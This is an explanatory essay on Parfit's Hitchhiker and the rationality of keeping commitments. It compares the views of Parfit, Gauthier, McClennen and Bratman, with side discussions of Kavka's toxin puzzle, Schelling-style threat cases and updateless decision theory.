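# Parfit's Hitchhiker and the Rationality of Keeping a Commitment: Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman

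## The hitchhiker case and Parfit's answer

The Hitchhiker case is a thought experiment about promises that no longer benefit the person who made them when it is time to keep them. A driver stuck in a desert can get home only if a stranger believes that he will pay a reward on arrival, but once he arrives he has nothing to gain by paying. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) used the case to examine the familiar view that a rational person does whatever will be best for himself. He concluded that the driver can have good reason to become someone who pays, even though paying would be irrational. David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Michael Bratman, philosophers who worked on commitment and planning in the same period, gave the earlier commitment more weight in the later choice than Parfit did.

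### The driver and the stranger

Parfit tells the story in the first person. His car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver there, a stranger. He cannot pay anything then, so he promises a great reward if the stranger drives him home. But he is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, so he knows that he would not pay once he was home. The stranger does not believe the promise and leaves him in the desert for the night.

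The passage does not contain the word "hitchhiker", and nobody's life is at stake in it. In the version that now circulates as "Parfit's Hitchhiker", the traveller is dying of thirst and the price of rescue is 100 dollars from a cash machine in town. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) told this version in *Timeless Decision Theory*, and the AI Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker* repeats it.

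Suppose getting home is worth 1,000 to the driver, paying the reward costs him 100, and a night in the desert is worth 0. He then ends up with 1,000 if he gets home and doesn't pay, 900 if he gets home and pays, and 0 if the stranger leaves without him.

The reasoning works backwards from the driver's arrival home, when the ride can no longer be taken back. Paying would then leave him with 900 and keeping the money would leave him with 1,000, so a man who never does what is worse for himself keeps the money. The driver can foresee this in the desert, so any promise he makes there is a lie, and the stranger can see that it is. The stranger, who wants the reward but doesn't expect to get it, drives on, and the driver ends up with 0. The outcome worth 1,000 was never open to him. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep his promises even when doing so is worse for him, he would have had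 900.

This result depends on several assumptions that Parfit mostly leaves unstated. Preston Greene spells them out in his doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013). The driver must care only about getting home and keeping his money, not about keeping promises or rewarding people who help him. He must be unable to bind himself in the desert, and the stranger must be unable to make him suffer for breaking a promise. If any of these assumptions fails, the driver faces a different and easier problem. For instance, if he could sign an enforceable contract, he would do so, and once home he would find it cheaper to pay than to break it.

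Greene also corrects Parfit on the role of transparency. In Parfit's version, the stranger can see whether the driver believes his own promise. This would help little if the stranger suspected that the driver, however sincere now, would change his mind at home. The stranger needs a reliable prediction of what the driver will do, and reading the driver's face matters only as a way to get one. The prediction does not have to be perfect. Greene supposes a 90 per cent chance of rescue for someone who would pay and a 10 per cent chance for someone who would not. With the payoffs above, the payer can expect 810 on average and the non-payer 100.

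Parfit rejects the objection that the driver, who always does what is best for himself, ought to be able to decide in the desert to pay, since the stranger would see that decision and take him home. The driver knows that paying will be worse for him once he is home. He also knows that he is never self-denying, meaning that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do," Parfit writes. If the driver does manage to decide to pay, he must believe that he will not always be never self-denying, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. The driver who gets home is therefore no longer never self-denying, and his rescue confirms that a different disposition is better for him.

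The reply works, but it depends on what Parfit stipulates about the driver's character. It shows that a man who is never self-denying, and knows it, cannot sincerely decide to pay. Unless a rational man must be never self-denying once he gets home, which is the point in dispute, it does not show that a rational man could not sincerely decide to pay.

### A theory that is bad for its followers

Parfit tests a view he calls the Self-interest Theory. Its central claim is that each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that his own life go as well for him as possible. It also claims that a person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself, and that he acts irrationally if he does something he believes will leave him worse off. The theory does not specify what makes a life go well, which might be happiness, the fulfilment of desires, or a list of goods such as knowledge and the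 development of one's abilities. A person who is never self-denying behaves roughly as what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximizer, choosing on each occasion the act with the best expected results for himself from then on.

In Parfit's terminology, a theory is "indirectly individually self-defeating" when someone who tries to achieve the aims it gives him achieves them less well on the whole. Sometimes this happens through incompetence. A man who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it, and who keeps getting caught, does badly by his own interests, but the fault lies in his judgment, not in a theory of rationality. The driver makes no such mistake. Each of his acts is at least as good for him as any other he could have performed. He does badly entirely because he is never self-denying and the stranger knows it.

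Parfit denies that the Self-interest Theory condemns itself. The theory does describe the never self-denying disposition as the supremely rational one to have. But the only substantive aim it gives anyone is that his life go well, and being rational is part of that aim only where it makes his life go better. The theory also applies to changing one's own character, as it does to any other act. If the driver could have made himself trustworthy before setting out, then according to the theory he had most reason to do so, and it was irrational of him to stay as he was. He spent the night in the desert because he did not do what the theory recommended. Parfit compares the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and cannot be blamed if the patient refuses and dies.

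The driver may be never self-denying because he believes the theory and cannot bring himself to do what he thinks irrational. Parfit answers that the theory then implies that he should try to stop believing it. He might need a hypnotist, who would also have to make him forget the visit. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" when it implies in this way that everyone should believe something else. He grants that one would like the truth about rationality to be less convoluted, but he sees no reason why it must be. A theory is meant to be true, and people may be better off not believing a true theory.

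The theory therefore implies that the driver should become trustworthy. It also implies that when his trustworthiness leads him to pay, the payment is irrational, because it leaves him with 900 when he could have had 1,000. Stephen Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, explains that these verdicts do not contradict each other because they concern different acts, acquiring a disposition and later acting on it. Parfit measures each directly against the same aim, the driver's good, and a disposition that serves this aim well may still produce some acts that do not. Darwall notes that moral philosophers will recognize this pattern, since consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, have long held that a good person may be disposed to do things that are occasionally wrong.

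On Parfit's account, the second verdict need not trouble a trustworthy driver. His example is Kate, a writer who cares so much about her books that she sometimes works herself into exhaustion and depression. Kate thinks that happiness is what matters, so she believes this overwork is irrational. But she would avoid it only if she cared less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would be worse. She can say that her acts are irrational but that she is not, because it would be irrational to rid herself of the desire that causes them. The trustworthy driver can say the same when he pays. His act is irrational and loses him 100, but he would not have got the ride without the disposition that leads him to pay.

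Suppose the driver can change his character. If he fails to become trustworthy, he has acted irrationally, and if he succeeds, he will act irrationally when he pays. Either way, he does something the theory classes as irrational. One might well think that no acceptable theory of rationality could make this unavoidable, or could imply that people should make themselves act against the theory.

### Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery

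Parfit answers both complaints with an example based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* studied threats and bargaining. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. The robber orders the man to open the safe where he keeps his gold, and threatens to start shooting his children, one by one, unless the gold is out within five minutes.

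Both obvious responses are bad. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway, since any of them could give the police the number of the robber's car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to make his threat believable. But the man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks some before the robber can stop him. He reels about the room and tells the robber that he loves his children and so wants them killed. When the robber tries torture, he cries, "This is agony. So please go on." The robber now has less reason to fear him as a witness, and since threats don't work on someone in this state, the robber can only flee. The man may injure himself or his children before the police come, but he has no gun, so this risk is small compared with the one he has escaped.

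Taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but Parfit says that what the man does under its influence is very irrational. Parfit uses the term "rational irrationality" for cases in which it is rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. If there can be such cases, it is no objection to the Self-interest Theory that it sometimes advises people to make themselves so disposed, or that it leaves them, like the man in the house, with no course free of irrational acts.

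The example also serves as a counterexample to a principle that would have rescued the payment. According to this principle, if it is rational for someone to cause himself to have a motive, and irrational for him to cause himself to lose it, then it cannot be irrational for him to act on it. While the robber is in the house, the man's madness meets both conditions. It was rational to induce and it would be irrational to cure. His acts are still crazy, so the principle is false. A defender of the driver's payment therefore cannot argue simply that trustworthiness was a rational thing to acquire and that whatever flows from it must be rational too. (The principle might not have covered the payment in any case. Once the driver is home his trustworthiness has done its work, and unless he expects to need someone's trust again, it is not clear that losing it would be irrational.)

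Gauthier objected that the crazy acts in the example benefit the man, because they convince the robber that threats are useless, and so would be rational on anyone's view, including Parfit's. Parfit (2001) answered this objection in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* by changing the story. The robber now watches the man swallow the drug and knows what it does, so he needs no further convincing. The man then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, but these acts achieve nothing. It is hard to call them rational, and common sense suggests that the amended example soundly refutes the principle as Parfit states it.

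It is less clear how much the robbery case proves about the driver. Darwall points out that the drugged man's behaviour follows no recognizable principle of conduct. Gauthier's claim that an act can take its rationality from the disposition behind it concerned dispositions to choose in accordance with a principle, so he could have accepted Parfit's verdict on the robbery and kept his own on promises. The drug works by stopping the man from deliberating, whereas a driver who keeps his promise when he gets home knows what he said in the desert and why the stranger believed him, and can offer these facts as his reasons for paying. They may be poor reasons, but the robbery case cannot establish that, because nobody in it acts on reasons of that kind. To call the payment irrational, Parfit still has to rely on the Self-interest Theory's own claim that it is irrational to do what one believes will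 be worse for oneself.

### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes a case that separates forming an intention from acting on it. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If at midnight you intend to drink it the following afternoon, he will put a million dollars in your bank account in the morning, hours before you would have to drink. A brain scanner will determine whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money.

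The offer is harder to take up than it looks, because if you plan to collect the money and then pour the toxin away, you do not intend to drink it. The contract also forbids outside incentives, such as a legal agreement to give all your assets to your least favourite political party if you fail to drink, as well as hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the relevant facts. You therefore have to form the intention unaided, knowing that in the afternoon you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.

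Kavka thinks you cannot form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. He holds that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting, and that the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink but not a reason to drink. If intentions were commands that people gave themselves, you could issue one at midnight and collect the money. In his view, reasons for action limit what a person can intend, just as evidence limits what he can believe. This is close to Parfit's point about the driver who tries to decide to pay, though Parfit appeals to what the driver knows he will do and Kavka to what you will have reason to do.

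The toxin puzzle and the driver's case differ in what the later act accomplishes. Drinking the toxin makes the drinker sick for a day and benefits nobody, since the billionaire pays for the intention and does not care whether the toxin is drunk. Paying the 100 benefits the stranger, who went to the trouble of taking the driver home in order to be paid. Someone could therefore think it foolish to drink but sensible to pay, so Bratman's answer to the toxin puzzle, which depends on whether one would later regret having followed through, does not automatically settle the driver's case. Under the Self-interest Theory, the difference does not matter unless the stranger's gain makes the driver's own life go better. Once he is home, the driver has 1,000 if he keeps the money and 900 if he pays, but he would still be in the desert if the stranger had expected him to keep it. The question is whether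 it is rational for him to pay.

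## Gauthier: from rational dispositions to rational plans

Gauthier thought it rational for the driver to pay, but he gave two different reasons. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) argues that paying expresses a disposition that serves the driver well. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues instead that promising and paying, taken together, leave the driver better off than if he had promised nothing. Parfit's objections to the earlier argument show what a better one would have to explain.

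### The disposition that serves you best

*Morals by Agreement* argues that people who care only about satisfying their own preferences still have reason to keep fair agreements. Its sixth chapter answers Thomas Hobbes's "Foole", who may grant that making an agreement is rational but doubts that keeping it is rational when he would do better by breaking it. Gauthier models the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by breaking their agreement, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it. A straightforward maximizer breaks the agreement, while a constrained maximizer keeps it, provided she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated. Among straightforward maximizers she expects no such gain, so she breaks it too.

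Suppose everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Let c be what each person gets when both keep the agreement, d the smaller amount each gets when both break it, and p the probability that the other person is a constrained maximizer. A straightforward maximizer can expect only d, because nobody will cooperate with him. A constrained maximizer can expect pc + (1 − p)d, which is greater than d whenever p is above zero. Gauthier concludes that constrained maximization is the rational disposition. He then counts an act as rational if it expresses that disposition, even when another act would have given the agent more.

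The transparent driver's case is simpler because only trustworthiness gets him home. Trustworthiness is therefore the rational disposition, and paying is rational because it expresses that disposition. Parfit agrees with Gauthier that the disposition is rational but denies that paying is.

Real people are rarely transparent, so Gauthier assumed only that they are translucent, meaning that others detect their dispositions more often than chance would allow, though not always. The hitchhiker numbers can illustrate the difference, though the example is not Gauthier's own. Suppose strangers rescue a trustworthy driver with probability p and an untrustworthy one with probability q. The trustworthy driver always pays, so he can expect p(1,000 − 100), while the untrustworthy driver can expect q(1,000). If p is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the trustworthy driver does better, by 810 to 500. If strangers are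 poor judges and q is 0.85, he does worse, by 810 to 850. With these payoffs, the trustworthy driver does better only when q is less than nine-tenths of p. If the reward were 500 instead of 100, he would do worse even when q is 0.5, by 450 to 500.

Gauthier's own condition for the prisoner's dilemma also depends on how many other people are constrained maximizers. A constrained maximizer gains when she meets another and they recognize each other, and she loses when she mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a constrained one. When there are fewer constrained maximizers, she has fewer chances to gain and is more often at risk of being cheated. The driver doesn't face this risk, because the stranger has already brought him home by the time he has to pay.

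Some well-known objections to Gauthier's argument don't apply to the driver, because he moves second and knows what the stranger did. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains that two constrained maximizers might never start cooperating. If each will cooperate only when she expects the other to, each may wait for the other, and neither can work out from their dispositions what to expect. Gauthier's chooser also treats other people's dispositions as fixed, although those people are supposed to be rational choosers like her. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, contends that the argument may therefore suit only a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier called the choice among dispositions a heuristic device, but Mintoff thinks the same difficulty returns when one asks which disposition it is rational to have. In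 the driver's case, the doubtful step is the inference from a rational disposition to a rational act.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, challenges that step by asking what the disposition consists in. It might be a fixed psychological mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by a hypnotist, which makes the driver hand over the 100 whatever he then prefers. The mechanism would explain the payment without making it rational, and it is doubtful that the payment would be voluntary. Alternatively, the disposition might be a new preference for keeping agreements, strong enough to outweigh the 100. The driver would then pay voluntarily and rationally, but only because paying had become what he most wanted, so he would no longer be constraining himself. Gauthier wanted the driver to pay voluntarily while constraining himself. MacIntosh also asks why a driver who can drop the disposition should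 keep it after it has got him home.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit pursued that last question in *Bombs and Coconuts*, which he completed in 1994 and published in 2001. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has made himself into someone who always fulfils his threats, and he hopes to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other protects his freedom by making himself into someone who always ignores threats, and he has every reason to expect this to work. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

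Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. The islander acquired his disposition that way, so the principle implies that he should keep his coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted such conclusions, but later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. The islander presumably no longer has that reason, since he is about to die for keeping his coconut.

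In Parfit's next version of the story, the islander would have died some time ago if he had not learned to ignore threats. Acquiring the disposition was therefore good for him on balance, even counting the death it is about to cause, so Gauthier's amended principle again implies that he should refuse to give up the coconut. But a rescue party has just landed, and he will soon be free if he hands it over. It would plainly be rational for him to lose his disposition now if he could. Parfit sees no reason why it should still be rational to act on a disposition that it would be irrational to keep, merely because it once saved the islander's life.

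Gauthier could avoid this objection by requiring that the disposition be making the agent's life go better when he acts. The islander may then hand over the coconut, but the driver may also keep his money for the same reason. Once the driver is home, his trustworthiness is no longer useful to him, unless he is already negotiating a new agreement. If he can break his promise safely, he would do better to lose his trustworthiness just long enough to break it.

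One could object that a truly trustworthy driver couldn't do this, and that it cannot be rational to do what one is unable to do. Parfit replies that if the islander cannot bring himself to part with the coconut, this does not make his death rational, because the strength of a disposition may excuse an act without giving a reason for it.

Parfit's argument is strongest when applied to threats. He grants some appeal to the claim that someone who has gained from being trustworthy should remain trustworthy after it becomes a burden. The driver even satisfies Gauthier's amended principle, since acquiring his disposition left him with 900 instead of 0. But Gauthier stated the principle for all dispositions. To restrict it to promises, he needed to explain why promises differ from threats and from the resolve to ignore threats.

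Gauthier also needed a better argument for his view of rationality. His early argument started from the Self-interest Theory. People who accept that theory would do better if they came to believe Gauthier's view instead, so by the theory's standard they should believe it, and Gauthier concluded that his view was true. In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a dilemma for this argument. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe by its standard.

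Gauthier later dropped the Self-interest Theory as a premise and argued directly that people would do better if they accepted his view. Parfit replies that a belief's usefulness is not evidence of its truth. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. They would then have a practical reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false. Even without demons, contradictory beliefs about rationality might be useful to different people, and these beliefs cannot all be true.

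Gauthier also argued, in reply to David Lewis on nuclear deterrence, that someone who endorses a policy cannot consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit replies that a policy may bring its benefits without those actions. The driver gets home because the stranger can see his disposition to pay. The payment comes afterwards and is an unwelcome side effect. Someone can sensibly accept a treatment without thinking its side effects are good for him.

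### Judging a way of deliberating

*Assure and Threaten* begins with a story that Gauthier adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that, and both will do better if they harvest together. The neighbour will help first if he expects help in return. But the farmer is retiring to Florida after the harvest, cares nothing for his neighbour and is a poor liar. Once his own crops are safe, helping his neighbour will take work and bring him no benefit. The farmer therefore faces the same problem as the driver in Parfit's case.

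The farmer needs to give what Gauthier calls an assurance, a sincere statement that he will help, which is stronger than a report of his intention but lacks the moral force of a promise. He cannot give it if he believes that he will later have better reason to stay at home. This is true even if his reasons favour helping now and will favour staying at home only after the harvest, because if he foresees that change, he already knows that he will not help. One can still say, much as Parfit does, that the farmer should convince himself that helping will be rational, even though it won't be.

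Gauthier traces this advice to a mistaken comparison between action and belief. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone reasons, and good reasoning tends towards true beliefs. Parfit's side assumes that acts have a similar independent standard, that an act should be part of the life that goes best from then on. Gauthier denies that single acts have such a standard. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. A farmer who will deliberate in favour of returning help can now sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return it, and this assurance leads the neighbour to help him. His way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so is the help it leads him to give.

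This argument avoids Kagan's dilemma, since it neither starts from the Self-interest Theory nor infers that a belief is true because it is useful. But it does require that acts can be rational because the way of deliberating that selects them is useful, which Parfit disputes. Gauthier admits that his opponent's account is not formally inconsistent. He objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim, and that nobody should accept such an account if another is available. Parfit is not persuaded, because if someone rewarded crazy reasoning about ordinary facts, reasoning that way would be useful but still crazy.

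### Which assurances to honour

Gauthier cannot hold that one should honour every sincere assurance. Suppose a man foolishly promises to meet someone tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to anyone, it is rational for him to miss it. But it would be too lenient to say that it is rational to honour only those assurances that it was rational to give. Under that rule, if he carelessly offered 100 dollars for something whose owner would have accepted 50, he would be free not to pay, and an owner who knew that he treated excessive offers this way would refuse to deal with him.

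Gauthier's test compares the life a person can now expect if he does what he said he would with the life he could have expected if he had given no assurance. If honouring the assurance leaves him at least as well off as having given none, he should choose only among acts that he could have intended when he sincerely gave it. If it leaves him worse off, the assurance has proved foolish, and he should do whatever is best for him from then on. That may still mean keeping his word, for example to protect his reputation.

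The driver passes the test easily, since paying 100 leaves him with 900 and without an assurance he would have had 0. He should pay even if he learns on the way home that the stranger would have accepted 50, which would have left him with 950, because the test does not compare his bargain with the best one available. A promise of 1,100 would fail, since paying it would leave him at −100, which is worse than the 0 he would have had in the desert. He would keep his money, and because he can foresee this, he could not sincerely have offered that much.

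The test also implies that you should drink Kavka's toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. To make this less strange, Gauthier imagines a device that straps you to a couch overnight with a tube in your mouth and releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the million would be well worth the miserable night. Deciding to drink would be an easier way to get the same money. But the comparison shows only that you would benefit from being certain to drink, and leaves open whether someone who lies unstrapped in the morning, with the money already in the bank, has a reason to drink. Gauthier thinks the earlier reason for forming the intention carries over, so he treats the stranded driver and the toxin drinker alike. His test does not take into account the stranger's trouble in driving the man home.

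### Failed threats

Gauthier uses the same test to separate promises from threats. In another of his farming stories, two neighbours maintain a shared lane. One proposes to stop, since the other needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The other threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out. If it fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane, whereas without the threat he would have had one, though he would have had to maintain it alone. Carrying out the threat leaves him worse off than if he had never made it, so it fails the test. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat.

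Gauthier had earlier defended nuclear deterrence by arguing that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was rational to act on it after an attack. He gave this up in 1994. Someone whose threat has failed has learned that making it was not to his advantage, however sensible it looked beforehand. A farmer whose neighbour has helped him has learned no such thing, because his assurance got him what he wanted. Gauthier's amended principle lacked this distinction between keeping a promise that worked, as the driver does when he pays, and carrying out a threat, which a deterrer does only after it has failed.

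Carrying out a threat can still be rational if the threat belongs to a policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating on one occasion may cost more than it brings in, but the firm should compare its position with what it would have been without the policy, and the policy may have earned many times what it cost. This reasoning does not extend to an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so no rational policy could require carrying out such a threat.

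Parfit did not take this later work into account, but his islander example seems to pose a problem for it. Suppose the islander has a policy of ignoring threats, and this policy once saved his life. Even if he keeps his coconut and dies, he has lived longer than he would have without the policy. His refusal then appears to pass Gauthier's test, although rescue is waiting on the beach.

### Promises that may turn out badly

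The new test also rules out some assurances that an agent could expect to benefit from giving. Gauthier changes the harvest example so that mutual help has a 0.8 probability of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 0.2 probability of being worth 0. Harvesting alone is worth 5. His expected value from exchanging help is (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 0) = 6.4, so he would like to give the assurance. But if he is unlucky, helping will leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, and under the test he will not have to keep the assurance.

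He can therefore sincerely offer help only on condition that his luck holds. That offer is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8 to the neighbour, who refuses it because harvesting alone is worth 9. Both men lose because the farmer cannot give an unconditional assurance, which would have been worth 10 to the neighbour.

Gauthier considered revising his account so that the farmer would honour his assurance if giving it had been reasonable on what he knew at the time. This would save the risky harvest. But Gauthier rejected the revision because it would also commit people to carrying out apocalyptic threats that had seemed worth the risk when they made them. He conceded that no account of reasons can guarantee that a life goes best as judged from every point in time.

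Finkelstein (2013), in *Pragmatic Rationality and Risk*, argues that the difficulty Gauthier noticed about deterrent threats extends to assurances that involve risk. The difficulty affects pragmatic theories generally, meaning theories that judge a plan by whether people fare better when they act on it. Finkelstein explores whether the Chance Benefit Thesis, the claim that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, could save such theories. The unlucky farmer would then have received a good chance of 8 in return for his assurance, and might have reason to honour it. But a deterrer whose threat has failed also had a good chance of success. Unless something else distinguishes the two cases, the thesis could bring back the case for retaliation that Gauthier had just given up.

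### Whether the driver's aims must change

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, doubts that Gauthier's theory, in either form, supports even the safe promise. In the desert, the driver's own good gives him reason to form the intention to pay. Once he is home, it gives him reason to form a new intention, to keep the money. His aims have not changed, so the standard that recommended the first intention now recommends dropping it. The stranger can foresee this, so the driver is in the same position as a straightforward maximizer.

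Gauthier can answer that his test limits the driver to acts he could have intended when he gave his assurance, rather than judging a new intention by its future benefits. Keeping the money is not one of those acts. But MacIntosh can ask why a driver who cares only for his own good should go on using that test once he is home. Deliberating this way was useful because it got him a ride. Now that he has had the ride, using the test only costs him 100. Parfit made the same complaint about dispositions.

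MacIntosh also finds a conflict in how Gauthier's later theory treats threats. Intending to retaliate may greatly benefit someone, but according to Gauthier a rational person cannot form that intention. She could, however, have somebody brainwash her into desires that would make retaliation rational for her, which would also benefit her. Gauthier's theory seems both to recommend this arrangement, for its benefits, and to forbid it, for the intention it would produce. Gauthier had complained that on his opponent's view a rational person must outwit her own rationality, but his own view leaves her in much the same position when a threat would be useful.

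MacIntosh's remedy is for the driver's aims to change before he promises, so that he cares more about keeping this promise than about the 100. That change serves his original aims, because it gets him home, and when he pays he will be doing what best serves the aims he then has. He will have no reason to change back, since that would frustrate his new aim. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person would need no hypnotist for this. Her desires would change when it was useful, much as her beliefs change when she gets new evidence. The same reasoning applies to threats, so a deterrer should come to want retaliation.

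A driver with these new aims acts rationally when he pays, even by Parfit's standard if his life goes better when he gets what he now wants. But he is no longer the original driver, who cared only about getting home and keeping his money. In revising constrained maximization, McClennen tried to show that the original driver could pay without changing what he cares about.

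## McClennen: carrying out the plan one resolved on

McClennen came to the driver's problem through the more general question of how someone should make a series of choices when he can foresee that he will not want to finish what he starts. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argued that such a person can rationally adopt the best plan and carry it out because he adopted it, even though nothing forces him to. He called this resolute choice.

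### Ulysses and the Sirens

Ulysses is sailing home past the island of the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to them. He chooses whether to have his crew tie him to the mast. If he stays untied, he must choose between sailing on and going to the Sirens when he hears the song. Beforehand, he would most like to sail past untied, and he would rather sail past tied up than go to the Sirens. Once he hears the song, he will prefer going to them to sailing on.

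McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, takes the story from the economist Robert Strotz and models it as a decision tree with two steps. He leaves aside the possibility that the song overpowers Ulysses, as an addictive drug might. His Ulysses can still reason when he hears the song and learns nothing new, but he reconsiders the voyage based on what he wants at that point.

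A myopic Ulysses plans to sail past untied without considering how his preferences will change, and ends up with the Sirens. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts the change and adopts only a plan that he will complete, so he precommits by having himself tied up. A resolute Ulysses plans to sail past untied and does so. He could change course if he learned something new about what lay ahead, but he keeps to his plan as long as events turn out as he expected.

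### Separability

The sophisticated Ulysses expects to go to the Sirens unless something stops him. This prediction requires more than the principle that people should choose by consequences, because Ulysses ranks the consequences differently before and during the song. It also requires the assumption that only his preferences at the time of choice count, and only among the outcomes he can still reach.

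McClennen traces this assumption to a principle he calls separability. It requires a person at any point in a plan to choose as he would if he faced the same remaining options and outcomes afresh, with no earlier choices behind him. For the driver, this means choosing as he would if he were at home, had promised nothing, and could either keep 1,000 or give away 100 of it. If he cared only about his own good, he would keep it all. Separability therefore requires him to keep it all after his rescue too, whatever he said in the desert.

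Separability and choosing by consequences together allow one to work backwards. Since the last choice has a fixed answer, one can replace it with its result, evaluate the choice before it, and continue back to the start. McClennen does this for a game with the same structure as the hitchhiker case, in which higher numbers mark outcomes a player likes better. If A and B cooperate, each gets 4. But if B helps first, A can take the help and give nothing back, which leaves A with 5 and B with 1. B foresees this and would protect herself, leaving both with 2. A therefore does best to start with a safe alternative worth 3 to each, such as paying a third party to guarantee A's good conduct. Both would prefer 4, and only A's readiness to take the 5 prevents it. McClennen assumes that each player can anticipate the other's reasoning, an assumption that plays the same role as the driver's transparent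 face in Parfit's story.

### Three drivers

A myopic driver sincerely means to pay but would change his mind at home. A stranger who can predict this, and not just detect the driver's sincerity, leaves him in the desert with a payoff of 0.

A sophisticated driver doesn't plan to pay, since he knows he wouldn't carry out the plan. Parfit's story gives him no way to bind himself, so he is stranded too. Suppose instead that he could irrevocably instruct an escrow agent to pay the stranger 100 from his account, for a fee of 30. He would then get home with 870. A resolute driver plans to pay, is believed, and pays, so he ends up with 900 without needing an agent.

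The song changes what Ulysses wants, but the driver prefers 1,000 to 900 throughout. Even in the desert, he would most like to get home and keep the money. His situation is what changes, because once he is home, keeping the money can no longer lose him the ride.

An agent following updateless decision theory, a proposal from AI theorists, also selects a whole policy from an earlier standpoint. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that the agent picks a rule for acting without taking its present observations into account, and so does what it would have wanted to precommit to. Writers disagree over how close this is to resolute choice, partly because some understand resoluteness as an ability to commit oneself and others as a sensitivity to how one arrived at the present choice.

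### The cost of precommitment

McClennen's main argument is that sophisticated choosers do worse by their own standard. The driver who hires an escrow agent pays 30 for something he could have done himself. Precommitment also reduces his freedom, since someone else now acts for him, and his flexibility, since he can't undo the arrangement if circumstances change. Ulysses, tied to his mast, risks a mutiny. McClennen makes the same complaint about societies that rely on enforcement to make people follow rules. Enforcement uses up resources, and the surveillance it needs destroys privacy.

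McClennen thinks that only the agent's own habit of choosing separably makes these losses necessary. If nobody could avoid them, they would be no objection to separability. If he is right, anyone who insists on separability must accept that a fully rational person will do less well than someone capable of a special kind of "irrationality". Decision theorists already argue this way against myopic choice. They hold that a myopic person has good reason to become sophisticated, because a clever trader can lead him through a series of exchanges that is certain to lose him money. McClennen replies that resolute choosers do better still, so by the same reasoning one should become resolute.

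Defenders of separability can object that the better plan is not available, because people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out. McClennen presents this objection in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book, where it implies that anyone who tries to be resolute will end up behaving myopically. As a psychological claim, this is sometimes true, and McClennen accepts that someone who doubts his own capacity to choose rationally has less reason to rely on resolve. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem for the view. But the claim that no rational person could carry out the plan assumes separability, the principle McClennen is challenging.

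The argument from cost does not, however, clearly separate McClennen from Parfit. Parfit also holds that the driver should make himself trustworthy if he can, and a trustworthy driver would need no escrow agent. McClennen and Parfit disagree about whether the driver acts rationally when he then pays, and the 30 saved on escrow does not settle that.

### Preferring to pay

McClennen's account of the payment also differs from Gauthier's. A constrained maximizer keeps her agreement to her own disadvantage, and can seem to act against her own preferences. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, holds that a resolute agent never acts against his preferences among acts at the time of choice. Those preferences depend on the plan he is carrying out. The resolute driver still thinks 1,000 a better outcome than 900, and would keep the money if he faced the choice afresh.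 But he prefers to pay when paying completes the plan that got him home.

Preferences that vary with context have a bad reputation, in part because the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. McClennen acknowledges this, but suggests that in some situations such preferences are useful and hence rational. Parfit would dispute the inference from useful to rational, as he did when Gauthier argued from the usefulness of a disposition.

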